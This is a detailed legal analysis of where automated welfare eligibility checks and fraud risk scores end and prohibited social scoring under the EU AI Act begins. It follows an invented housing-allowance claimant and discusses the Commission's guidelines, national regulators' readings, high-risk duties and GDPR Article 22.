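# Where automated eligibility scoring ends and prohibited social scoring begins

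## What separates an eligibility check, a fraud risk score and a social score?

Governments pay benefits such as pensions, unemployment benefit and help with rent to people who meet conditions set by law. Most agencies that pay them now use software for part of the work. It may calculate what a person should receive, compare that person's records with those of other agencies, or flag suspicious claims. In the European Union, the AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, covers this software if it counts as artificial intelligence. The Act bans "social scoring", which most people associate with a state rating its citizens, but it allows much of the scoring of benefit claimants, subject to conditions.

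Three cases explain most of the public concern. In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019, and the government resigned over this in January 2021. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme produced around 433,000 faulty debt notices by income averaging, which spreads income reported for a long period evenly over shorter ones, regardless of when the person earned it. In Michigan, the state unemployment agency's software issued fraud findings against tens of thousands of claimants between 2013 and 2015, many of them wrongly. The Dutch and Australian figures come from *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation*, a legal analysis of automated benefit decisions.

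### Why agencies automate

The most obvious reason is volume. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions pays benefits to about 24.3 million people, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). From a sample of claims, it estimates that it overpaid £9.9 billion, or 3.2% of the money it paid out, in the financial year ending in 2026. Fraud, including cases where reviewers only suspected intent, accounted for 2.2 percentage points of that, claimants' honest mistakes for 0.6 and officials' mistakes for 0.4. In the United States, federal agencies estimated that they made about $186 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2025, meaning payments they should not have made or made in the wrong amount, according to *Payment Integrity* (2026) from GAO, the congressional auditor.

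Looking for these errors by hand takes many people. Britain's Targeted Case Review, in which staff check existing claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, began with seven agents in February 2022. By early 2025 it drew on thousands of the ministry's own staff and about 2,600 more from a contractor, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). By March 2025 they had reviewed 1.15 million claims, saving an estimated £581 million, or roughly £500 a claim. The ministry is also under pressure to reduce fraud and error, which have led auditors to qualify its accounts for 37 years running.

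Automation can also benefit claimants. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency decides around 65 to 71% of parental benefit cases without a caseworker, and parents with simple cases have no reason to want a caseworker involved.

### One claim, from application to repayment

Leila is an invented claimant in an invented EU country. She works part-time as a cleaner, has one child and rents a flat for €800 a month. Her country pays a housing allowance equal to the part of the rent that exceeds 30% of household income.

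When someone applies online with an identity card, a lease and payslips, software can first check that they are who they claim to be. Ireland's welfare office has used facial recognition to catch people who register twice, by comparing applicants' photographs with those of past applicants, according to Human Rights Watch's *How the EU's Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net*. Identity checks don't determine whether someone is entitled to a benefit, but they can make it harder to claim. British auditors found in 2019 that only 38% of Universal Credit applicants managed to verify their identity through the government's online service, and many of the others had to take their papers to a local office.

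Next, in the eligibility check, the agency applies the legal conditions of the benefit (income, household, residence) to one person's facts. Leila earns €1,600 a month. Thirty per cent of that is €480, so the allowance is €320. A programmer can write this rule as code, which will give the same answer for the same facts every time, but will also repeat any mistake the programmer made. In January 2021 the French family benefits agency, the CAF, updated its software to recalculate housing allowances every three months from the previous twelve months' income. It later admitted delays and errors for 1 to 2% of about six million recipients, or at least 60,000 people by Human Rights Watch's calculation.

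Some months into the claim, the agency uses data matching, which compares its records with those of other agencies to find discrepancies. The tax office recorded €1,900 of income for Leila in March, but she had declared €1,600. The match establishes that the two records differ, but not which is right or whether the difference matters. The extra €300 was arrears from her employer for work she did before she claimed, and under her country's rules that money does not count.

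The agency cannot open every file, so it must select some for review. Officials might draw files at random, follow up tip-offs, or open every file with a mismatch above a set sum. They might also use a risk score, which estimates from patterns in past cases how likely a claim is to be wrong or fraudulent. To build one, analysts take claims that caseworkers have already reviewed, record which were wrong, and fit a statistical model to the features those claims tended to share. Suppose claims from people with irregular hours and a recent change of address went wrong more often than others. Leila has both, and the model gives her a score of 0.31. The agency opens any file above 0.25, so the system flags her, meaning that it selects a person or claim for investigation. Britain has run a model of this kind since May 2022 on requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, and high-risk requests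 are referred to a caseworker.

A caseworker then asks Leila for her payslips, sees the arrears and leaves the allowance unchanged. Software can also recommend an outcome, withhold payment until she replies, or close the case without a caseworker.

The last stage is recovering money from people an agency has overpaid. Leila owes nothing. But if the agency had taken €1,900 as her normal pay, the formula would have given €230 instead of €320. Over a year, the software would have calculated a debt of €1,080, sent her a letter and started deducting instalments from her allowance. Something similar happened in France after the 2021 update. A woman in Poitiers found a debt of €1,400 on her account, and the caseworker she contacted recognised a software error but could not correct it in the system.

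### Four kinds of system

So far the software in Leila's case has made a calculation from legal rules, matched data and produced a risk score. A social score, in the everyday sense, is a general rating of a person that follows them across areas of life. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a non-binding text first published in February 2025, gives an example in which a government rates its citizens on their social contacts, online activity, purchases and punctuality with bills. People with low ratings struggle to get public services, cheap loans, flats and jobs. If Leila lived there and paid several electricity bills late, she could lose the housing allowance and then be turned down for her next flat.

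Leila could challenge some of the four much more easily than others. She can redo the calculation by hand, since it uses a published rule and her own facts. She can settle the data match with a payslip. She has much less to dispute in the risk score, because it draws on what happened in other people's cases. The Commission's guidelines cite a 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, in which the EU's Court of Justice described the logic. The scorer places a person in a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group did. A score of 0.31 can be a good estimate for people with irregular hours and a new address even if Leila's claim is correct to the cent. None of her documents can refute the score, so she can only prove her claim right after the flag has brought an investigator to her file.

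A risk score and a social score share that weakness, and engineers could build both with the same statistical method. They differ in scope. The score on Leila's file concerns one benefit and is used only to decide whether somebody looks at the file. A social score has no such limits on the data it uses or on the decisions that officials and companies base on it. The limits on a risk score depend on how an agency runs its system, and the agency can loosen them gradually, by adding a data source one year and passing the scores to another department the next.

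### Hit rate and false flag

The hit rate is the share of flagged cases in which investigators find an irregularity. If they review 100 flagged claims and find irregularities in 30, the hit rate is 30%.

A false flag is a flag on someone whose claim was correct. The same 100 reviews include 70 false flags, and Leila's is one of them.

A hit rate means little unless one knows what random selection would have found. In 2024–25 Britain's Targeted Case Review found that 20% of the claims it reviewed were incorrect, less than the 24% the ministry had expected and the 24% found in the ministry's own random sample. According to the National Audit Office, the ministry says the two exercises are hard to compare because the random sample counts errors from 10p upwards, while the reviews look for larger ones. That is a fair point, but it is still unclear how much the targeting added.

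Housing Benefit is the British counterpart of Leila's allowance. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that two-thirds of the claims an automated system had marked as potentially high risk over three years were legitimate. In the pilot, by contrast, two in three high-risk cases had been receiving the wrong amount, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the data. It also reported that the needless checks had cost about £4.4 million.

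So the hit rate in live use was about one in three. According to the ministry's latest statistics, 18 in 100 Housing Benefit claims are wrong, down from 20 the year before. The periods and definitions don't match exactly, but on these numbers the system probably found errors more often than random selection would have. It also led to investigations of more than 200,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

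A flagged claim that turns out to be wrong is not always fraudulent. Overpayments made up 6.2% of Housing Benefit spending, and the Department for Work and Pensions attributes 3.6 percentage points of that to fraud, 2.1 to claimants' errors and 0.5 to officials' errors. A model trained on claims that turned out wrong will therefore flag people who misread a form as well as people who lied on it.

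### Where the AI Act puts a risk score

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, which has been banned since February 2025. It allows high-risk systems only if they meet duties on data, oversight, documentation and accuracy. Chatbots and some other systems have only disclosure duties, and the Act sets no rules for the rest. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. According to the Act's *Recital 58*, this is because people who claim such benefits typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position towards the authorities that pay them. The high-risk duties for uses such as benefits start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission, after a 2026 amendment delayed them.

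Two of Leila's four systems are easy to classify. The calculation of her allowance is at most high-risk, and it may not count as AI at all if the software only follows fixed rules. A general rating of her as a citizen is prohibited. The fraud risk score is harder to classify. It serves a single lawful purpose, as the calculation does, but it rates her by personal characteristics and other people's conduct, much as a social score would. Lawmakers and regulators have to decide when such a score becomes prohibited social scoring.

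The European Commission treats some fraud scores as high-risk and others as prohibited. Its *Essential Services*, a page of guidance for users of the Act, includes among its high-risk examples a scoring system for social housing or unemployment benefits that uses demographic, behavioural and financial data to predict fraud or long-term dependency. The example applies only if the system is not a prohibited practice. An agency therefore cannot tell from it whether its own score is prohibited.

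The European Commission's guidelines on the ban come closer to an answer, with an example similar to Leila's case. A welfare agency estimates the probability of fraud among recipients of household allowances. The practice is prohibited if the estimate relies on characteristics with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality, an internet connection, behaviour on social platforms or performance at work. The agency may use lawfully collected data that is relevant to allocating the benefit. On that reading, the model can include Leila's rent, income and household, but could not include a spouse's nationality. Her recent change of address is harder to classify, because it is relevant to a housing claim but may also be a better indicator of who she is than of whether her claim is correct.

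The ban could apply even though she lost no money. Under the guidelines, being singled out for extra inspections on suspicion of fraud is unfavourable treatment, even without proof of damage, so the request for her payslips could be enough.

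## What does the EU ban on social scoring prohibit?

Singling Leila out for a check can count as unfavourable treatment, but that is only one of the conditions in Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act. The ban applies only if all five of these hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people, or groups of people, over a certain period of time.
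3. It does so on the basis of their social behaviour, or of personal or personality characteristics, whether known, inferred or predicted.
4. The resulting social score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment of some of them.
5. That treatment happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity.

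As interpreted in the European Commission's guidelines, the first four conditions cover most AI systems that score benefit claimants for fraud, so whether the ban applies usually depends on the fifth.

### The conditions one by one

The ban applies both to the company that supplies a scoring system, which the Act calls the provider, and to the body that uses it, the deployer. An agency that builds its own model is both. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the ban covers use at any point in a system's life, so it also applies to models launched before it took effect. The ban does not cover software too simple to count as AI, whatever its effects on people.

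Evaluating people means judging them in some way, while classifying them only means sorting them, for example by age or height. The European Commission accepts a number from 0 to 1, a ranking or a label as a score, so Leila's 0.31 counts, and a red mark on her file would too. According to the Danish digital agency's guidance on the ban (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der foretager social bedømmelse*, 2025), a system that produces no score and only gathers information for a person to assess later does not evaluate anyone. Plain data matching probably falls outside the ban for the same reason. Scores given to companies also fall outside it, unless they add up ratings of individuals and directly affect those individuals, as a single score for all of a firm's employees might.

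The words "over a certain period of time" are the hardest to interpret. The European Commission takes them to describe the data, although they seem to describe the evaluation. An agency that scores each claim only once can therefore still fall under the ban if its data span a period. The Commission's example is a refugee camp where cameras and motion sensors record people over time and software estimates who might try to leave. A one-time rating that uses data from one very specific context falls outside the ban, but the Commission warns against attempts to get round the condition.

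Digitaliseringsstyrelsen gives an example that is more favourable to agencies. A landlord's system scores each new applicant once, using information that nobody later updates or monitors, and Digitaliseringsstyrelsen concludes that the time condition is not met. The two approaches could give different answers for a benefits office that scores applicants once, on the day they apply, using three years of tax and employment records. The Commission's approach seems better here, because otherwise an office could avoid the ban by deleting each score and calculating a new one. Leila's score draws on months of irregular hours and a house move, so it probably meets the time condition.

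Almost any information about a person will satisfy the condition on behaviour and characteristics. The European Commission counts paying debts, volunteering, obeying traffic rules and dealing with public bodies as social behaviour. Its list of personal characteristics includes income, address, household members, profession, health, level of debt and type of car. These characteristics can be known, inferred or predicted. Known characteristics are mostly verifiable facts, such as the rent in Leila's lease. Software might infer from other records that she lives with a partner, or predict from patterns that she will soon lose her job. Under the guidelines, these differences are relevant to how accurate and fair a score is, but all three types count. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen assumes that most AI systems that assess people will meet this condition.

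The ban also requires a causal link between the score and the worse treatment, but the treatment need not have happened yet. Because the ban covers selling a system as well as using it, the European Commission considers it enough that the system is intended to produce such treatment or capable of it. The score need not be the sole cause. The ban may still apply when a caseworker adds her own assessment, as long as the software plays "a sufficiently important role". The guidelines apply that phrase both to the software's part in producing the score and to the score's part in the final decision, but don't define how much is enough. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen asks whether the score was a direct or substantial cause.

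Leila's agency opens every file above its threshold, so the score alone decides whom it checks. If a caseworker instead chose files after seeing the score alongside tip-offs and data mismatches, it would be harder to say what caused a check. An agency that buys its scores from another organisation faces the same question, because the European Commission extends the ban to scores that one body produces and another uses.

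"Detrimental" treatment involves some harm, whereas "unfavourable" treatment only means that someone fares worse than others. Neither has to amount to discrimination in the legal sense. EU discrimination law protects people on grounds such as sex, age and ethnic origin, but the ban could also protect someone whom an agency treats badly because she paid her bills late. The European Commission adds that rewards can count, because an agency that moves some people up a housing queue moves the rest down. Almost every fraud score meets the condition of detrimental or unfavourable treatment, since its purpose is to select people for inspection.

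The last condition can be met in either of two ways. The first is that an agency treats people worse in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The guidelines give the example of a public labour agency that uses chronic illness or addiction, along with age and education, to decide who gets help finding work. The second is that the worse treatment is unjustified or disproportionate, as when a municipality withdraws benefits from residents whom its software rates as untrustworthy, partly because they returned library books late or put rubbish out on the wrong day.

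Regulators do not always restate these alternatives accurately. The Bundesnetzagentur says the data in the Commission's household allowance example, such as ethnic origin and skin colour, have "no connection to the persons". Ethnic origin is plainly connected to the person, and the test in the Commission's example is whether it is connected to the assessment of fraud.

### Who must prove what, and what a breach costs

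Each EU country has market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act. When one of them checks a scoring system, the European Commission expects the provider and deployer to show that the practice is legitimate. They have to explain how the system works and which data it uses, and show that the data came from lawful sources and relate to the context where they use the score. They also have to show that the system performs as intended and that any worse treatment of people is justified and proportionate. Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen likewise puts the burden of proof on operators.

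This is a considerable advantage for the regulator, but the rule on the burden of proof comes from non-binding guidelines, not from Article 5(1)(c), and it concerns checks by authorities. If Leila went to court herself, she would depend largely on national rules of evidence and would probably not know which data the model had used.

The European Commission suggests that complying with the duties for high-risk systems will help an agency avoid breaching the ban. But the ban took effect on 2 February 2025, almost three years before those duties start to apply to benefits systems. Until then, an agency may have to produce evidence about its data and its system's accuracy that the AI Act does not yet require it to collect.

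A company that breaches the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento. The Act lets each member state decide whether and how much to fine public authorities, so a benefits agency could face a large fine in one country and none in another for the same model. The provisions on supervision and enforcement have applied since 2 August 2025. No regulator had announced any action over social scoring when the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, published *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

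The Commission published the guidelines on 4 February 2025, but heise online's *AI Act in practice* explained that it still had to adopt them formally once they had been translated into all the official languages. The Commission adopted them in July 2025, and the translations have been available since 29 July. In the February text, paragraphs 149 and 150 set out the conditions, 165 deals with inspections, 171 with the burden of proof and 173 to 177 with what the ban does not cover. The section on the time period is 4.2.1(b) in both the February text and the Danish translation that Digitaliseringsstyrelsen cites, but it has moved from page 53 to pages 55 and 56. Paragraph numbers from February therefore need checking against the adopted text before they are cited in a legal document.

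### How lawmakers widened the ban

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, was narrower. It covered only systems used by public authorities, or on their behalf, to rate people's "trustworthiness". In a joint opinion that June, the EU's data protection authorities welcomed the idea of a ban and argued that it should also cover private companies.

The final text no longer limits the ban to public authorities, and the European Commission's examples of prohibited scoring now include a life insurer that sets premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank. Lawmakers also removed the word "trustworthiness". During the negotiations, they extended the ban to scoring groups of people and added "inferred" characteristics to the known and predicted ones.

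For benefits agencies, the removal of "trustworthiness" probably matters more than the extension to companies, because the 2021 text already covered public bodies. Under that text, Leila's agency could have argued that its model estimates whether a claim is correct, not whether the claimant is honest. Section 1's figures for Housing Benefit give that argument some support, since many incorrect claims come from honest mistakes. Under the final text, the agency would have to argue that it was not evaluating or classifying Leila at all, which is difficult when the model's inputs are her working hours and her address.

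The preamble to the 2021 draft described social scoring "for general purpose", a phrase that fits an overall rating of a citizen much better than a fraud check on one benefit. The corresponding passage of the final Act, Recital 31, omits this phrase, which would have confined the ban to general ratings. Lawmakers also added a sentence at the end of the recital, under which the ban should not affect lawful evaluations of people for a specific purpose.

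China has no national score that rises and falls with each citizen's everyday conduct, though many people imagine one when they hear of social scoring. Its social credit system, which the government set out in a 2014 plan, is a loose collection of records and blacklists that courts, ministries and local governments keep, many of them about whether companies obey regulations. The best-known list names people who have failed to comply with court judgments, often over debts, and can stop them from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. Some cities, including Rongcheng in the east, have given residents points, but these local schemes had mostly modest consequences. Sesame Credit, which foreign reports have often confused with the state system, is a commercial score from the company behind the payment app Alipay. If an EU country copied the court blacklist exactly, Article 5(1)(c) might not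 apply to it, because a list of debtors needs no AI.

### Is a fraud risk score a social score?

On 18 December 2024 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked for public comments on the ban, according to DataGuidance's *AP requests comments on prohibiting social scoring AI systems*. CAIDP Europe, part of a research centre on AI and digital policy, responded by urging an unambiguous ban without loopholes. Amnesty International Nederland (2024), with the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and a Dutch committee of human rights lawyers, described what a broad ban would cover. Their memo is dated 2 February 2024, but the correct year is probably 2025, because the memo answers the December 2024 call and cites a report from November 2024.

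Amnesty International Nederland and its partners centrally claim that risk profiling produces social scores. They define risk profiling as estimating, from one or more characteristics, the chance that someone will break a rule, when nobody has a concrete reason to suspect that person. They argue that authorities that do this are rating people's reliability using statistics about others. The memo applies this argument to social security, work, housing, education, health care, migration, finance and the courts. On this view, Leila's 0.31 is a social score because the agency had no evidence against her when it opened her file.

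The wording of the Act supports this argument well. Article 5(1)(c) contains no exception for detecting fraud, although lawmakers did write exceptions into neighbouring bans. The ban on predicting crime from a person's profile exempts systems that support a human assessment of verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity, and the ban on reading emotions at work exempts medical and safety uses. Lawmakers could have written a similar exception for welfare fraud models if they had wanted one. But the memo relies heavily on the absence of individual suspicion, which is not one of the five conditions either.

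Calling a risk score a social score also does not make it illegal. Amnesty International Nederland and its partners accept that the ban's other conditions must hold, so they make a further argument about the partnerships through which Dutch authorities share data. One of these links about 170 municipalities with the tax office, the immigration service, the labour inspectorate and several benefits agencies. Amnesty and its partners argue that once such a partnership has pooled its data, the data no longer have any connection with the context in which an authority collected them.

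That goes too far. Leila's allowance depends on her income, and the tax office is an obvious place to check it. If every transfer between agencies cut the link, no model could use the income data that the agency has to verify. The European Commission rejects so strict a rule by allowing fraud estimates that use relevant, lawfully collected data. The memo is more persuasive about some kinds of data, such as the electricity and water consumption that Dutch authorities used in an earlier fraud system, or the travel history that it says Denmark's benefits authority used.

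Narrow readings of the ban rely on the last sentence of Recital 31, which excludes "lawful evaluation practices" carried out for a specific purpose under EU and national law. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a "high threshold" for the ban and places fraud detection outside it if the detection uses relevant data and proportionate safeguards. BioDiritto reads the guidelines similarly.

The structure of the Act also favours this reading, since it would be odd for lawmakers to write detailed high-risk duties for systems that assess claimants and ban nearly all such scoring in the same law. But as the Bundesnetzagentur points out, a system on the high-risk list is still illegal if it meets every condition of a ban. The list shows that lawmakers expected some scoring of claimants to be lawful, but it doesn't show which kinds.

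Recital 31 is also weaker support than it seems. A recital helps courts to interpret a law but does not bind them, and the EU's Court of Justice held in the Nilsson case in 1998 that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from a law's provisions. The recital's protection is also partly circular, because it covers only evaluations that are already lawful. According to the European Commission, the recital spares scoring that serves a specific purpose, uses data from a related context and has justified and proportionate consequences. These requirements largely restate the fifth condition in reverse, so the recital makes little difference to whether a fraud model is prohibited.

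Both camps can accept that Leila's score classifies her by personal characteristics and leads to an inspection. Amnesty International Nederland and its partners would presume that such a score is illegal until the agency proves otherwise to a high standard, while defenders of the narrow reading would presume that a fraud check with a legal basis is lawful. The European Commission has sided with Amnesty on the burden of proof, at least, since it expects the agency to justify its data and its treatment of claimants. It has sided with the narrow reading on the substance, because it accepts fraud detection as a legitimate purpose and condemns only particular data and consequences. That compromise fits the text better than either presumption, though only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

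In 2025, the Dutch regulator published a summary of the responses to its request for feedback on the social scoring ban. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks feedback on AI social scoring prohibition*, a report in the marketing trade press, lists government institutions, foundations, companies, industry bodies and researchers among the respondents. They warned that openness about how a score works does not guarantee fairer results. They said it may increase people's trust in the procedure, but people tend to rely too heavily on the score, so those with low scores fare worse and find it harder to recover. Respondents also raised the risk of discrimination in risk profiling and pointed to a 2024 Dutch parliamentary report on the fight against social security fraud. They asked for independent audits and for ways to challenge a result.

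These are the views of people who chose to respond, and an agency cannot use them to determine whether its own model is legal. But the point about over-reliance is relevant to the ban's condition that a score must play a sufficiently important role. If caseworkers usually follow the score, an agency cannot escape the ban merely by having a caseworker sign off on each decision. A regulator would need to know how often caseworkers depart from the score.

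## Which scoring of benefit claimants does EU law allow, and on what terms?

Scoring that falls outside the social scoring ban must still follow other rules. Annex III of the AI Act lists most systems that help decide who gets a benefit as high-risk. EU data protection law limits automated decisions about people, and the AI Act also bans some systems that predict crime from a person's profile.

### What the high-risk list covers

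Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or contractors acting on their behalf, use to evaluate eligibility for benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The most detailed reading of it is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under these guidelines, evaluating eligibility includes working out how much a person should receive and checking again after payments have begun. A system needs only one of the listed functions to be high-risk, so one that only assesses eligibility qualifies even if it takes no part in the later decision, as does one that only reclaims money.

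Leila's housing allowance is an essential benefit because the European Commission includes housing benefits in that category, along with unemployment, sickness and family benefits, minimum income support, social housing and childcare. The Commission excludes tax remission because it does not consider it a benefit as such, even if it helps people financially. If Leila's country supported tenants by cutting their income tax instead of paying an allowance, the same fraud score might fall outside point 5(a), although a false flag would cause her just as much trouble. Point 5(a) also does not cover systems that assess claims only from companies or merely decide which official handles an application.

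Point 5(b) of the AI Act's high-risk list covers credit scoring but exempts systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, a system qualifies for this exemption only if detecting fraud is its main intended use. Point 5(a), which covers public benefits, has no such exemption, so an agency that looks for fraud among claimants will have duties that a bank looking for fraud among borrowers may not.

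### Flags, minor tasks and profiling

Software that only selects files for a caseworker to read can still be high-risk. The European Commission gives an example close to Leila's case, in which a system analyses applications for a benefit such as sick pay and flags possible errors or signs of fraud, and a caseworker then assesses each flagged claim. The Commission treats this system as high-risk because a flag determines whether an applicant faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possibly refusal. The example concerns new applications, but the same reasoning should cover Leila, because later checks also count as evaluating eligibility.

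Article 6(3) of the Act exempts systems on the list that only perform narrow procedural tasks, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. Providers judge for themselves whether their system qualifies, but they must document their reasons and register the system, according to the text of Article 6 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

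The European Commission accepts that tools for translating applications or summarising medical reports can be exempt from the high-risk category. A chatbot that gives a caseworker facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, can also be exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's case is high-risk. Software that spots incomplete forms so that staff can return them may be exempt, but software that ranks documents or labels them as more or less useful probably isn't.

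A fraud score cannot qualify for the exemption, because the Act withholds it from any system that profiles people. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability, behaviour or economic situation. In its opinion *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) gives the example of software that selects everyone above a certain amount. This is profiling if the agency chose the amount because people above it tend to present certain risks, but not if a different statutory rate applies above it, because the software is then applying the law to an established fact. Software that profiles a group and marks 1% as risky has also profiled the other 99%, as low risk.

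By this test, the formula for Leila's allowance does not profile her, but the 0.31 does. Her agency could not solve the problem by splitting the system into one module that sorts documents and another that scores claims, because the European Commission treats components as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

### An example that assumes the answer

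The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example, cited in section 1, of a scoring system that predicts fraud or long-term dependency, and class it as high-risk as long as it is not a prohibited practice. Its inputs, "demographic, behavioural, and financial data", could include nationality, social media activity and unpaid bills. But the guidelines on the ban treat a spouse's nationality and behaviour on social platforms as unrelated to fraud. Two agencies' models could therefore both fit the description of the high-risk example, and one could still be illegal.

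The guidelines on the ban suggest complying with the high-risk duties as a way to avoid a breach, so they partly refer an agency back to those duties. Neither document gives a test for a model that mixes relevant data, such as income, with data of doubtful relevance, such as Leila's change of address.

Someone who will probably need unemployment benefit for years is no less entitled to it today. An agency could easily justify using a prediction of long-term dependency to offer her training early, but could hardly justify using it to refuse or delay the benefit. Yet the European Commission classifies the system as high-risk because it materially influences whether applicants receive benefits. If the prediction alone had that influence, the treatment would probably be unjustified, which is one way to meet the last condition of the ban.

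In the Commission's defence, classification guidelines only have to explain which systems are on the high-risk list, and the text may still change. The Act required the Commission to provide these guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December. The final version will not be binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, but national regulators will be expected to follow it.

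### What the Act requires of a permitted system

The provider of a high-risk system, which may be the agency itself, has seven main duties. As the European Commission summarises them, it must:

- assess the system's risks and reduce them;
- use good-quality data, to limit discriminatory results;
- log the system's activity, so that others can trace a result;
- document the system in enough detail for authorities to check it;
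- give clear information to the organisation that uses it;
- provide for appropriate human oversight;
- make the system accurate, robust and secure.

Public bodies that use such a system must also assess its impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Under *Article 27*, as published by the European Commission, the agency must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people it is likely to affect. It must identify the specific risks of harm to those groups, describe its human oversight, and set out what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment if something changes.

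Article 27 does not require the agency to wait for the authority's approval or to assess whether the system finds enough errors to justify the harm it may cause. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal article on the duties of public bodies, argues that the assessment is a minimum standard and that national authorities may demand stricter scrutiny before an agency starts using a system.

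Testing a fraud model for discrimination can require data that an agency would not normally be allowed to process, such as claimants' ethnic origin. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that delayed the high-risk duties, allows providers and users of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. An agency that uses a model someone else built is allowed, but not required, to process sensitive data for this purpose.

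### When the duties start

The duties for benefits systems start on 2 December 2027. Under the amendment, the Act applies to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that launches a fraud model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before it has to meet the duties, unless the model's design changes significantly first. A fraud model may need regular retraining as new cases come in, and the recital that explains the rule does not address whether retraining counts as a significant change.

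Lawmakers justified the delay partly by the lack of technical standards, which tell providers how to comply in practice. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The amendment does not change the date of the social scoring ban. As Section 2 described, an agency may have to justify its score before the Act requires it to collect the evidence. For a model already in use, that gap can last five and a half years. A regulator investigating a benefits model in 2028 may find that nobody recorded which data led to a flag.

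Data protection law fills part of this gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the AI Act leaves it in force. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an agency must investigate the risk of discrimination before it starts selecting people automatically, and must reassess that risk periodically.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a general prohibition, but a national law can authorise such decisions if it contains suitable safeguards.

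The Court interpreted Article 22 in the SCHUFA case, decided on 7 December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. When she asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA told her the score but described its method only in broad terms. It argued that it only supplied information and that banks made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants would have no one to hold to account, because the bank does not know how the score was calculated and the company that does know would not count as the decision-maker.

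The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reads the SCHUFA judgment as covering scores that banks almost always follow, so that the score in effect decides who gets credit. The comparison with benefits is imperfect because a low credit score may lead straight to refusal, while a fraud flag usually leads to a check. Most of the Housing Benefit claims that the British system flagged turned out to be correct, so the flag did not determine the final result. In Leila's agency, however, the score always determines whether somebody checks her. Whether the judgment applies to her therefore depends on whether the check itself affects her significantly.

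### The Dutch dispute over selection tools

The Dutch tax authority automatically selects some tax returns and benefit applications for manual checks. In April 2024 the government asked the data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, whether processing tax returns this way required new legislation. In October the regulator advised that agencies may make automated risk selections without a specific law if an official with a meaningful role then judges whether the person should face any consequences. It said they do need a specific law if the computer alone decides on the consequences. They also need one if the system automatically stores or shares the results for other purposes, because this will readily count as a significant effect.

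Much of the argument is about how a check affects the person. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the extra time and effort of a light, routine and expected check does not normally affect someone significantly, and neither does a greater chance that their mistakes are found. An increased chance of serious consequences can, as can effects that last a long time, recur or spread to other contexts. A request for Leila's payslips would be a light check. If the agency also withheld €320 a month until she replied, she might be unable to pay her rent. She might also be flagged every year, because her hours will probably still be irregular. The regulator tells the tax authority to adapt its selection rules or its checks to prevent such repeated effects.

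Amnesty International Nederland and its partners would presume profiling of this kind illegal. The Commission's view that an inspection can be unfavourable treatment does not necessarily support them, because "unfavourable" in the AI Act is a lower threshold than "significantly affects" in the GDPR. An inspection could count as unfavourable treatment under the AI Act's ban and still be too minor for Article 22 of the GDPR.

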